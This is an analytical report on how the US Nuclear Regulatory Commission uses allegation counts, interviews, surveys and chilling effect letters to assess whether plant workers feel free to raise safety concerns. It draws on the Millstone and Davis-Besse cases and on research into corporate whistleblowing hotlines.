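The median describes a typical site, but some sites differ greatly from it. An earlier edition of the NRC's onsite table lists 30, 11, 29 and 21 allegations for Watts Bar from 2016 through 2019. Twelve allegations in a year would have been low for that site, but above the threshold for a closer look if the median was three. Quad Cities averaged fewer than two a year from 2020 through 2023, so its 11 allegations stand out more against its own history than against the median.

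The number of allegations at Harris rose from zero in 2021 to 6 in 2024 without reaching the threshold for a review. If the NRC compared each site with its own past, it would notice such a rise sooner, but a site with long-standing trouble would look normal. Staff can make both comparisons because they look at the median and at five years of figures for each site, but only the comparison with the median has a fixed threshold.

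The median also moves with the whole industry. Allegations to the NRC fell by more than half from 2016 to 2020. Six reactor plants had closed and one construction project had stopped, but in their report for 2020 NRC staff said this couldn't explain a fall that large. To see whether people had lost faith in the program, they checked the share of allegers who wrote back to say that the NRC's answer was inadequate, which was low and steady. They also considered the pandemic, since fewer people on site might mean fewer quarrels and mistakes, but the decline had started long before it. They thought better workplaces were the most likely reason.

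In 2021 the number of allegations rose by about 40 percent. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Trends Report Shows Increase in Allegations* (2022), a law firm's summary, says the NRC suspected that remote work had held the earlier numbers down but couldn't verify it.

A rule based on the median doesn't respond to industry-wide swings like these, which is appropriate if remote work caused them. But if workers across the industry became more afraid to call the NRC, the median would fall with the counts, and no site would stand out. The rule also has no lower threshold, so a site whose count drops to zero never qualifies for review.

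### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The NRC doesn't appear to have published a trends report on 2025 as of early October 2026. The list in its *Allegations Annual Reports*, last updated in July 2025, ends with the report on 2024. The agency's public tables include newer counts, so anyone can apply the 2024 rule to them.

In the January 2026 edition of NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*, the median for 2025 is two, whether or not you include the sites with none. That lowers the bar to 5 for a one-reactor site and 7 for a site with two. Going by the number of reactors, five sites are over it:

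- Palisades in Michigan, with 9
- Columbia, with 8
- Hatch in Georgia, with 7
- River Bend and Wolf Creek, with 5 each

The lower threshold makes these weaker signals than the ones in 2024. A one-reactor site that averages three allegations a year will reach five or more in 18 percent of years, even if its workers report independently. Wolf Creek qualifies with 5 allegations, although Harris had 6 in 2024 and wasn't reviewed. Because the median is a small whole number, changing it by one moves every threshold by a third.

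Palisades also shows how much the size categories matter. Its owner has been working to restart a reactor that shut down in 2022, which brings in contractors. If more than 1,000 people were on site, the count would have to exceed 9, and Palisades wouldn't qualify. The NRC's June 2026 edition also has slightly different numbers for 2025, with 8 at Palisades, 6 at Wolf Creek and 3 instead of 4 at Quad Cities. None of these changes affects which sites exceed the threshold based on number of reactors, but a difference of one could easily do so in another year.

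In the first half of 2026, Palisades had 6 more onsite allegations, Vogtle's two older reactors had 6 after none in 2025, Point Beach in Wisconsin had 5, and Saint Lucie had 2.

When a site exceeds the threshold, staff may have less evidence to consult than they had in 2024, when they could draw on the team inspection that the NRC carries out at each plant every two years for both Saint Lucie and Quad Cities. In notes from a public meeting on reactor oversight, the NRC describes a plan to move that inspection to its list of special and infrequent inspections, with new criteria for when to do it, and to put more hours into smaller annual checks. If a high count became one of those criteria, the median rule would matter more, because it would help decide which plants get the team inspection.

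## How does the NRC find out whether staff feel free to speak?

A low number of allegations can mean that workers have few concerns or that they aren't reporting them, so NRC inspectors also ask people at the plant whether they would raise a concern. But someone who is too afraid to raise a concern with a supervisor may also be too afraid to admit that to an inspector.

### Interviews during routine inspections

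Inspectors do most of this asking while checking how well a company finds and fixes its own problems. They follow the NRC procedure *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), the latest version of which took effect on 1 September 2026. A team now inspects each plant every three years instead of every two. The team usually has two people, who spend 64 to 81 hours on the whole inspection.

The first objective in the 2011 version of the NRC's inspection procedure was to give "early warning" of problems that could lead to closer oversight of a plant. None of the ten objectives in the 2026 version mentions early warning, though one is to confirm that licensees have a safety-conscious work environment. The team inspection's three tasks all concern how the licensee handles problems. Inspectors can also choose to study the climate for raising concerns as one of the seven to nine subjects they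 examine in depth each year.

If the NRC studies whether staff feel free to speak, it first looks at allegation counts and the company's own surveys and employee concerns records to decide how widely to ask. It should interview mostly people who aren't supervisors, from a range of departments, including contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. It can also hold focus groups of about eight to ten people or more, all at the same level, so that nobody has to speak in front of their boss.

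The NRC suggests questions along these lines:

- Is it worth your time to enter a problem in the company's system?
- Do you know of anyone who hesitated to raise a concern?
- Do you trust the employee concerns program to keep your name confidential?
- How do managers react when a safety concern holds up the schedule?
- Has anything happened in the past two years that would make you less willing to speak up?

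The question about colleagues may be the most useful of the five because people can answer it without admitting that they are afraid themselves. Inspectors should also watch for reasons to keep quiet other than fear of retaliation. A crew that already works too much overtime may keep quiet about a fault because its members would have to fix it.

The NRC gives examples of what should worry inspectors. One is that several people in a work group are unwilling to raise concerns with certain managers. Another is that allegations jump to at least twice the industry average, or stay above three times the average for two years. Unlike the median rule that NRC staff use in their annual review, these allegation thresholds don't adjust for the size of the site.

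### When inspectors return to ask more

If the first interviews suggest that people are afraid to speak up, a regional manager can order a follow-up under the NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (IP 93100, 2021). The original procedure covered only the freedom to raise concerns. In September 2023, NRC staff recommended widening it to all of safety culture, so that inspectors could press for changes before a plant fell to the third of the five rating levels that determine how closely the agency oversees it. A marked-up revision would make this change, but the September 2026 inspection procedure still uses the old title, so the NRC may not have adopted the revision.

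Inspectors start by reviewing 18 months of allegations, employee concerns and entries in the corrective action program. They look for cases like the one that prompted the inspection, and for pressures such as long overtime, repair backlogs or tight schedules. They then interview the people involved, their supervisors, the manager of the employee concerns program, and a few randomly chosen people from the same group and from others. They may also sit in on meetings to see how supervisors treat staff who raise a problem.

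Each focus group has 8 to 12 people picked at random from one work group. In the marked-up revision, inspectors choose the names from the site's organisational charts, so managers can't pick the most loyal staff. Inspectors aim to hear from 10 to 20 percent of each work group. The NRC estimates that the whole follow-up takes 40 to 80 hours.

That sample is large enough to find widespread fear if people answer honestly. In a hypothetical group of 50 people, 10 are afraid to raise concerns. If inspectors pick 10 people at random, there is an 8 percent chance that they will miss all the frightened ones. But if each frightened person has an even chance of hiding their fear from an inspector, the chance that nobody admits fear rises to 33 percent.

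This is another reason to ask people about their colleagues, since some of the 40 who aren't afraid may have noticed that others are. Asking in the right departments also helps, as the two sets of interviews at Saint Lucie showed.

### Why people give reassuring answers

The NRC tells interviewees that it will combine their answers and publish the results in a report without identifying anyone. Someone in a focus group of 12 may still worry that a colleague will repeat what they said. A participant who wants the NRC to deal with a specific concern should contact the inspectors separately, and the agency then handles the concern as an allegation.

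People also tend to describe themselves generously. When the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) surveyed US plants in 2010, staff rated their own responsibility for safety at an average of 6.54 out of 7 and management's commitment to safety at 5.07. A question that almost everyone answers with the top score can't help distinguish good plants from bad ones.

According to *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, managers "almost always" had a more positive view of safety culture than the staff they managed, though the size of the gap varied. A site that surveys many managers will therefore look healthier than one that surveys mostly technicians, even if their safety cultures are equally good.

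Managers can influence a survey without meaning to. INPO asked senior managers at each plant to announce the 2010 survey and encourage people to take part. This probably raised the response rate, but some employees may have taken it as a hint about which answers managers wanted. People who distrust the company may not answer, which leaves their views out of the average.

In its 2005 guidance, the NRC suggested ways to reduce these problems. Someone independent of the group being surveyed should run the survey, and staff should know in advance how the company will protect their identity and use the results. Companies can let people fill it in during working hours and leave space for written comments. The NRC also recommended interviewing people who are leaving, who may mention concerns they weren't comfortable raising while they worked there.

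### Surveys and outside assessments

Licensees run most surveys themselves or hire someone to do it. The NRC suggests asking whether staff know how to raise a concern, whether they would do so, whether they think the company's channels work, and whether managers can detect and prevent retaliation. Inspectors who review a survey should focus mostly on what the company did about the results, rather than on the survey's method. This saves time, but a company could respond well to a survey that asked the wrong people, and inspectors might not notice.

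According to the NRC's *Independent Safety Culture Assessment Followup* (2014), the agency can ask for an independent safety culture assessment if inspectors of a plant with degraded performance decide that the company hasn't properly considered how safety culture contributed. Under the 2025 version, NRC inspectors then check whether the company's corrective actions adequately address the assessors' findings.

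The NRC also has instructions for assessing a plant's culture. Two qualified assessors separately observe the same kinds of work, and the team reads the plant's assessments from the past five years. The team also asks for the company's investigation of the failures that led to the inspection, so the assessment normally begins after performance has fallen.

The NRC has surveyed its own staff too. In January 2018, it circulated a study of reprisal inside the agency, written by Renee Pedersen, who managed its programs for staff who disagree with official positions. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published figures from it after the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the report under freedom-of-information law. In the 2015 survey:

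- 68 percent of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation;
- 64 percent believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal;
- 20 percent had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction for raising a differing view about the agency's work.

Nearly 80 percent of staff typically answered the agency-wide surveys, so these figures are unlikely to reflect the complaints of only a few. The 32 percent who didn't say they could raise any concern may include people who were neutral or unsure. The study also found that there may have been only about five reports of reprisal in three years. A regulator that counted only those reports would not have known how many people were worried.

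The study also had results from people who had filed formal disagreements, but those results are far weaker evidence. About nine people seem to have answered in 2013. In 2016, every result was either 0 or 100 percent, which could mean that only one person replied. Lochbaum, a longstanding critic of the NRC, concluded that the agency had a chilled work environment by its own definition, and complained that it had acted against plants where fewer people were afraid. The survey supports his conclusion, but his complaint is harder to judge from percentages because there is no agreed score at which a workplace becomes unhealthy.

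### Letters about a chilling effect

When the NRC confirms that staff are afraid to speak up but has no violation to cite, it can send the company a *chilling effect letter*, which sets out the agency's concerns and calls for a response.

The investigation at the University of Missouri's research reactor began in May 2000 with two claims. One was that managers had discriminated against a senior research scientist for raising safety concerns. The other, from an anonymous source, was that managers had created a chilling effect. Investigators substantiated only the anonymous claim.

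The NRC had already cited the reactor in September 1994 for discriminating against two employees who raised concerns. The university's own investigations then found that staff feared retaliation, and the university took steps to fix this. The findings in 2000 made the NRC doubt that those steps had lasted.

In March 2001 the NRC wrote to the university's chancellor. Although it had found no violation this time, it used its general powers under the Atomic Energy Act to require a written reply under oath within 60 days. The university had to assess whether staff could report problems without fear and whether its earlier fixes were still working, and to present a new plan if they weren't. The NRC suggested that someone from outside the reactor do the assessment, and asked the university to present the results at a public meeting.

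The Wolf Creek case shows how the NRC combines allegation counts with other evidence. According to Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant*, the agency sent the Kansas plant a chilling effect letter on 19 August 2013, partly because allegations had been rising since 2010. The allegations included 19 concerns about the climate for speaking up, as well as claims of harassment and discrimination. The NRC hadn't substantiated many of them, but it thought the kinds of concerns being raised gave some indication of how well the plant dealt with problems.

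There were two other pieces of evidence from the months before the letter. In May 2013, OSHA concluded that a contractor, Enercon Services, had discriminated against a worker because he raised nuclear safety issues while putting up a fence around a cooling-water building. Enercon appealed. In July, NRC inspectors reported clear signs of improvement at the plant overall, but found that members of the quality assurance group didn't feel free to raise concerns with management or through the corrective action program. This was serious because the group's job is to find faults.

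The company met the NRC in January 2014 to explain its response. A manager said the company had been raising standards and hadn't got the balance right in quality assurance. It had also appointed a new chief executive to replace the one who had announced his retirement. In follow-up interviews, members of the group said the barriers were gone and things had improved, though Power Magazine doesn't identify the interviewers.

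If the rise in allegations was an early sign, the NRC took up to three years to respond with a letter. NRC staff could see from the number of allegations that something might be wrong at the site, and they learned from interviews which group to worry about. A survey of the whole plant might have missed the problem, because a few quality assurance staff have little effect on a site's average.

### Do survey scores track how well a plant runs?

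The main test comes from *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), which used a survey that INPO ran between June and August 2010. Morrow and Barnes worked at the NRC and Koves at INPO. The survey invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, 6,333 in total, and 48 percent responded. Dropping incomplete answers left 2,876 people from 63 sites, or 97 percent of US operating plants, with an average of 46 people per site.

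Staff rated their agreement with 110 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers looked for statements that people tended to answer alike, removed 50 that were repetitive, confusing or unrelated to the rest, and sorted the remaining 60 into nine factors:

- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
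- safety communication
- personal responsibility for safety
- priority given to safety
- training quality

The researchers then compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of performance, for both 2010 and 2011. A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. They expected negative correlations, since a higher score should go with fewer problems.

| Measure of performance | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | The same, 2011 |
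|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations from people at the site | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings linked to culture, all types | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Findings linked to human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Findings linked to finding and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Recurring themes in findings that still worried the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
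| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation has to be at least about 0.25 from zero to be statistically significant. Six measures passed that test in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three did in both years: unplanned shutdowns, chemistry, and findings about how the company fixes problems. Workplace accidents fell just short in 2011. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, so even a correlation of −0.45 leaves about 80 percent of the variation between plants unexplained.

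Sites with lower survey scores tended to have more allegations. The correlation between staff's willingness to raise concerns in 2010 and allegations the next year was −0.38. For a questioning attitude, the correlation with allegations was −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. This gives some support to the NRC's view that a high count can mean workers have lost confidence in the company's own channels. But the researchers used total allegations without adjusting for workforce size, so large sites with poor scores could explain part of the correlation.

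### Correlation and prediction

The 2010 figures can't show that a poor culture comes before poor performance, because they cover the whole calendar year and almost half of it had passed before INPO sent out the survey. Staff at a plant that had two emergency shutdowns in the spring might well rate its culture lower in June.

The 2011 figures look more like prediction, but a plant that does badly one year will often do badly the next. The survey might just reflect problems that the NRC could already see. To find out whether it adds anything, you have to remove the part of the relationship that runs through the earlier year's performance. If *S* is the survey score and 1 and 2 are performance in 2010 and 2011, the correlation that remains is

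*r = (r_S2 − r_S1 × r_12) / √((1 − r_S1²) × (1 − r_12²))*

where *r_12* is the correlation between the two years' performance. Morrow and colleagues don't make this adjustment. Suppose *r_12* is 0.6. For findings about fixing problems, the correlation for 2011 then shrinks from −0.27 to −0.06, so the survey adds almost nothing. But for allegations it only falls from −0.36 to −0.30, and for chemistry from −0.45 to −0.37. On this assumption, the survey did carry new information about those two.

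The researchers also tested all nine factors together and found that they explained 48 percent of the variation in allegations in 2011. With nine factors and 63 sites, random numbers would explain about 15 percent on average. The usual correction for this lowers the figure for allegations to 39 percent, which is still substantial. The corrected figure is 15 percent for chemistry, 11 percent for lost power, 10 percent for workplace accidents, and 6 percent or less for the other seven measures.

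The true link with performance could also be stronger than the table suggests. People at the same plant disagreed a lot, and the paper's statistics imply that only about 2 percent of the variation in willingness to raise concerns was between sites. With 46 answers per site, the averages for that factor are noisy, which tends to hide relationships. The averages also barely reflect small departments, since only 3 percent of respondents worked in chemistry, or one or two people at a typical site.

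Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They say that a single round of surveys can't establish cause and that the results may not apply to other industries.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A review of earlier work describes a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations where the correlations between safety climate and accidents went in the expected direction but weren't significant, and were weaker in the second year. In a five-year study, workers' safety behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate but the safety climate didn't. Lee's *Assessing safety culture in nuclear power stations* found 28 factors in a 120-item survey at three stations, and all but four were correlated with at least one of nine criteria. Three stations are too few to show whether stations with better scores run more safely.

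No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2010 study at US reactors. *Interpretive Guide to Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (King and Hammond, 2023) explains a later study of US nuclear waste cleanup, but cleanup is different work from running a reactor. A proper repeat would need several years of surveys at the same plants, with performance data for each year. INPO owns the survey data, so outside researchers would need its agreement.

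## Have workers' reports given warning of serious failures?

Serious failures are too rare to compare with survey answers the way Morrow and colleagues compared unplanned shutdowns and other everyday measures, so most of the evidence comes from case histories. The NRC examined two US plants in depth after they had serious problems. At Millstone, workers complained for years before its three reactors shut in 1996. At Davis-Besse, acid corroded a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining, and nobody noticed until 2002.

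### Millstone

Some of Millstone's troubles concerned refuelling, when workers move used fuel, which still gives off heat, from the reactor into a pool of water. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, describes how staff at Unit 1 often began moving fuel less than 150 hours after shutdown, the minimum wait the licence required. They also routinely moved the whole core, although the plant's safety studies assumed that only part of it would go into the pool. The pool therefore received more heat than its cooling system was designed to handle.

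An NRC case study describes how an employee, whose name is redacted, raised an issue about spent fuel with a company manager. The employee wrote that the company's answers were unsatisfactory and that the next step might be to contact the NRC. When the manager didn't reply, the employee wrote again, then took the concerns to the company's concerns program and the NRC.

The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year about the three-reactor Millstone site over roughly the decade to December 1995, according to its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996). By comparison, the average reactor site received ten in fiscal 1996, according to *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations* (Thompson, 1997), a paper from the agency's acting head of operations. A site with three reactors would normally get more than most, but Millstone's total was also the highest in the country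 in the first eight months of that fiscal year.

In December 1995 the NRC set up a group to review how the company and the agency had handled these reports. In a summary released the following October (NRC 1996), the group concluded that the vast majority of the concerns had little safety significance. However, many involved potentially important problems with procedures, quality assurance or the tags that control work on equipment, and a few proved significant for safety. NRC inspectors had already substantiated many of the allegations and cited the company for violations.

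The company, Northeast Utilities, had known for years what was wrong. In August 1991, more than four years before the shutdown, one of its own task groups reported a lack of trust and respect between employees and managers. Outside evaluators found in May 1995 that attitudes that hindered problem-solving had persisted, and a company review in January 1996 found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns. The NRC's group wrote that none of its findings were new.

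The NRC officially confirmed some of the retaliation only in 1999. After an independent team reviewed the investigation records, the agency cited the company for discriminating against three employees in 1993 and 1995. The team found too little evidence in a third case, about three dismissals in 1996. These findings came after the crisis was over, too late to warn a regulator about problems in the workplace.

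The NRC reacted slowly even though it had received the allegations. Its review group found that some staff saw allegations as a burden that took time from more important work, that the agency had underreacted to claims of discrimination, and that it lacked good methods for assessing whether people felt free to speak. According to Lochbaum, the NRC also knew about the refuelling practices and tolerated them until its Inspector General identified the violations.

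The high count didn't mean that everyone at Millstone was speaking up, since a few determined people can send a regulator dozens of allegations a year while their colleagues keep quiet. In its 1996 order, the NRC inferred from the large number of faults then coming to light at all three reactors that some employees had been reluctant to report them. In a 1997 survey that Lochbaum cites, 39 percent of the workforce knew of co-workers who had raised concerns and suffered for it.

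Millstone's failure was a long shutdown, not an accident. The allegations came years before the shutdown, but they also helped to cause it. The review group listed the significance of the substantiated allegations among the reasons why, in January 1996, the NRC put Millstone on its *watch list* of plants needing closer attention. The shutdown was therefore partly the regulator's response to the allegations. The faults that surfaced during the shutdown are better evidence of whether the allegations gave warning, because the allegations didn't create them.

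Unit 2 stayed shut for more than three years and Unit 3 for more than two, and Unit 1 never restarted. Before any reactor could run again, the company had to begin carrying out a plan for handling employees' concerns and hire outside overseers whom the NRC approved. The overseers had to report to the NRC at least every quarter, survey employees, and forward any allegation that a worker didn't want to take to the company or the NRC personally. In January 1999, the NRC staff sent the Commission its recommendation on ending the oversight (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*).

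### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse had just finished machining a nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. They examined the metal around it and found a cavity covering 20 to 30 square inches. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel to a thin stainless steel lining, which had been holding back the reactor's pressure though it was not designed to.

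The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When water leaks through a crack in a nozzle, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. The NRC and the industry expected the acid to form dry crystals, which do little damage. But in tests that simulated nozzle leaks, dissolved acid corroded steel at up to about 4 inches a year, according to the summary of a task force report from the NRC (2002). At that rate, acid would go through the lid in about 20 months.

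People at the plant and at the NRC had seen signs of the problem. The company had failed to fix long-standing leaks, and the NRC had known for years about symptoms of leakage. In spring 2000, almost two years before the discovery, the agency's senior resident inspector learned of boric acid deposits on the lid but didn't tell his supervisor or follow up. Lochbaum blames the company's managers for repeatedly obstructing efforts to clean and inspect the lid because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

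Staff at Davis-Besse apparently did report problems. In a 2003 letter to a member of Congress, which Lochbaum quotes, the NRC said that Millstone's employees had held back for fear of retaliation, whereas Davis-Besse's employees had raised issues that the company then handled badly or left uncorrected for long periods.

Survey figures in Lochbaum's report partly fit this contrast. In 2003, 15 percent of Davis-Besse workers knew of colleagues who had suffered harassment, retaliation or discrimination for raising concerns, compared with 39 percent at Millstone who knew of colleagues who had suffered repercussions. But 8 percent at Davis-Besse said it had happened to them, and 7 percent said they couldn't raise concerns without fear. The questions may have differed, and both surveys took place after the shutdowns, when the companies were under pressure to improve.

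It is unclear how many allegations the NRC received about Davis-Besse while its reactor lid was corroding. The plant wasn't among the five with the most allegations in early fiscal 1996. The task force's summary describes the evidence the NRC overlooked, including symptoms of leaks, plant performance data and lessons from foreign reactors, but doesn't mention allegations. Regional NRC managers were concentrating on other plants already under closer oversight. If few workers were reporting concerns, a rule based on allegation counts would have given those managers no reason to look more closely at Davis-Besse.

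Counting internal reports might not have helped either, because a company that receives many of them can look healthy. Measuring how long reports went without a proper fix would have tracked the problem more closely. Another company, which ran the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, later adopted similar measures, monitoring overdue fixes, extended deadlines and maintenance that staff had to redo. Three outside teams had concluded in 2003 and 2004 that late and ineffective repairs were the main problem there, and that many workers had come to think managers didn't care whether safety equipment worked. A manager can still defeat such measures by closing reports without fixing anything, so someone has to check the repairs too.

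Faults at other plants led to the discovery. In spring 2001, inspections at Oconee in South Carolina revealed cracks running around several nozzles, which could let a nozzle break off. The NRC then recommended that the most susceptible plants inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to wait until a refuelling outage in spring 2002. NRC staff began preparing an order to shut the reactor down, but accepted a shutdown date of 16 February after the company provided more information. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's report, says the cavity itself was found by chance.

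The task force called the event preventable and listed ten kinds of weakness at the plant, including managers' failure to question enough, a habit of treating symptoms to limit the effect on production, and a weak employee concerns program. Investigators who know the outcome will find such weaknesses more easily, and the summary includes no comparison with plants whose reactor lids were sound.

*Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, 2003) drew on a survey, observations and 88 interviews that outside consultants conducted at the plant in February 2003. They had asked for 96 interviews, and six of the eight that didn't happen were with people in operations. The consultants looked for five characteristics of a good safety culture, such as clear accountability, and found that none was yet clearly evident, though they saw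 significant efforts to keep reporting open. They noted that cultural beliefs don't change quickly, which is some reason to think the weaknesses predated the discovery. But the assessment came 11 months into a shutdown, so it is indirect evidence about how people worked in 2000.

The company paid a $5.45 million fine, then the largest the NRC had imposed, and restarted the reactor in March 2004. The NRC kept checking the plant, partly by reviewing 20 independent assessments, until it was satisfied in 2009 that the company had addressed the organisational problems.

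### Starting from the counts

Millstone and Davis-Besse are well documented because they failed. Judging whether a high allegation count is a useful warning also requires looking at sites that had high counts and didn't fail. Thompson's 1997 paper covers the four sites that ranked behind Millstone in early fiscal 1996.

| Site | Lowest to highest yearly count, fiscal 1992–1996 | Fiscal 1996 | What else was happening |
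|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 3 to 44 | 44 | Falling NRC ratings, a 13 percent staff cut, new managers |
| Salem | 4 to 37 | 37 | Staff cuts, new managers, confirmed retaliation in 1993 and 1994 |
| San Onofre | 4 to 28 | 27 | 190 forced redundancies, outsourced security, difficult union talks |
| Watts Bar | 32 to 68 | 32 | Construction ending, many contractors leaving |

Watts Bar averaged 56 allegations a year over the five years, more than Millstone's long-run average. The NRC gave it a full-power licence in February 1996, a few weeks after putting Millstone on the watch list. So a plant the agency considered ready to run and one in serious trouble had similar counts. Thompson's staff concluded that they couldn't identify the causes from the figures alone, partly because they had no matching figures for concerns raised inside the companies.

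Saint Lucie comes closest to being a second case in which allegation counts gave warning, since its NRC ratings fell as its allegations rose. But the jump to 44 allegations probably came after the decline had begun, because the ratings had dropped in each of the last two rating periods, and equipment problems and staff errors had been increasing for two years. Inspectors who visited in May 1996 found that employees weren't afraid to raise safety issues, although some doubted that the company would protect their identities.

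If only Millstone counts as a serious failure, this list contained one correct warning and four false alarms. That scoring is harsh, given the ratings at Saint Lucie and the retaliation at Salem, but a regulator that treated every high count as proof of a bad workplace would still often have been wrong.

Lochbaum lists seven other cases between 1997 and 2016 where the NRC stepped in over the working climate, and allegations played a part in at least four of them. In the year to July 1997, the NRC received 27 allegations from workers at the Zion plant in Illinois, 15 of them about discrimination or harassment. Six months later the owner announced it would close both reactors permanently, which Lochbaum attributes to the cost of fixing a long list of known problems.

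A drop in allegations does not necessarily mean that a plant's problems are solved. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, workers alleged a chilled work environment in 2006, and a company survey late that year found problems in two departments. Allegations fell in 2007 but rose significantly in 2008. In January 2009 the NRC wrote to the owner that its efforts to reverse the decline in the work environment needed more attention and better results.

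Even Lochbaum considers these interventions successful and lasting. He attributes later problems at several of the plants to causes such as poor maintenance and deficient procedures, not a poor safety culture. That distinction is hard to draw, because the NRC's own task force treated long-accepted faulty equipment and failure to follow procedures as part of what went wrong at Davis-Besse. Nobody can know how the plants would have fared without the interventions, either. In its review for 2022, the NRC again found problems with the climate for raising concerns at South Texas, where it had intervened in 1998.

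### A rough check with recent figures

Anyone can try a small version of this test with public data. The median rule picked out Saint Lucie and Quad Cities for 2024, based on allegation counts from the NRC's trends report for that year. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the NRC placed five reactors at four sites in its second performance category for 2025, none of them at Saint Lucie or Quad Cities.

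| Site | Onsite allegations, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Reactors in the second category for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and Hope Creek | 4 | 5 | 2 | Hope Creek |
| South Texas | 15 | 3 | 1 | Unit 2 |
| Summer | 3 | 2 | 1 | The only reactor |
| Watts Bar | 6 | 11 | 4 | Units 1 and 2 |

Three of the four sites had fewer allegations in 2024 than the median of three, and Watts Bar had one more. This comparison is far too small to show that allegations are unrelated to performance. The US has about 55 operating sites, and if you picked two at random, there would be an 86 percent chance that neither was one of these four.

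If high-allegation sites were three times as likely as the average site to end up in the second category, their chance would be about 22 percent instead of about 7 percent. Two such sites would still both avoid it 61 percent of the time (0.78²), so no overlap is the most likely result whether or not allegations are related to the risk. With two sites a year for ten years, you would expect about 1.5 overlaps by chance and 4.4 if the risk had tripled, a difference you could begin to detect.

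The result also depends on how long a delay you allow. Watts Bar's 11 allegations in 2023 would have exceeded the 2024 threshold, and NRC staff reviewed South Texas because of its 15 allegations in 2022. With a delay of two or three years, there is an overlap each time. Nobody has established the right delay, and an analyst who chooses one after looking at the table can get either answer, so a fair test would fix the delay in advance.

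The ratings are a poor standard for judging allegation counts in any case. The five reactors are in the second category because, in the NRC's words, they "need to resolve one or two items of low safety significance". Such items mostly concern equipment, procedures and events, so a plant can have none outstanding even if its workers are afraid to speak up. The ratings also apply to single reactors, while allegation counts cover whole sites, so Hope Creek shares its count with Salem's two reactors.

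Good ratings can also be wrong. Lochbaum writes that before the discovery, the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as the safest plant in its region, and perhaps in the country. At both Saint Lucie and Quad Cities, NRC inspectors followed up, and their work may have resolved the problems behind the allegations before those problems could affect a rating.

### Company hotlines

Researchers have much more data on employees' internal reports at ordinary companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and web reporting systems.

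The two professors described their results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), when their study covered more than 900 companies. They compared three measures of how actively employees used the system, including the number of reports, with lawsuits in later years. The figures below are for a company whose employees used the system one *standard deviation* more than average, which would put it ahead of roughly five in six companies if usage followed a bell curve.

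| | The following year | The following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

For a company with 50 pending lawsuits, 3.9 percent is about two. According to a U4 helpdesk answer that cites the published study, companies with more internal reports also had fewer and smaller government fines.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. They point out that companies with worse problems should have more of both, so differences in how serious the problems were can't explain the result and may have made the real association look weaker than it is. Measuring lawsuits in later years also makes it less likely that the lawsuits affected the number of reports.

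The harder objection is that good managers might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for reasons unrelated to the reports. Companies that used their reporting systems more were older and more profitable. Among larger companies, those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Stubben and Welch think the reports themselves help, because managers hear about problems in time to deal with them. Their data fit this explanation but don't rule out the other one.

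Which explanation is right matters less to a regulator. A high volume of internal reports could be a useful sign of good management even if the reports themselves did nothing. The explanation would matter if the regulator started rewarding companies for volume, because managers could then raise the number of reports without managing any better.

Companies can also lower the number of reports. Writing for NAVEX Global (2018), the two professors said that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, which is easy to achieve if employees don't know about the system or don't feel comfortable using it. They cited a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

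These findings need not conflict with the NRC's practice of treating a high number of allegations as a reason for concern. Stubben and Welch counted reports that employees made to their own companies, while Millstone's allegations went to the regulator, partly because the company's own channels had failed.

Stubben and Welch found no association between how heavily companies used their internal reporting channels and how many external reports they had. If good internal channels solved problems before anyone needed to call a regulator, companies that used theirs heavily should have had fewer external reports. External reports may be too rare to show a pattern, or people who report externally may have concerns that a hotline wouldn't have resolved. In either case, a regulator can't infer one count from the other.

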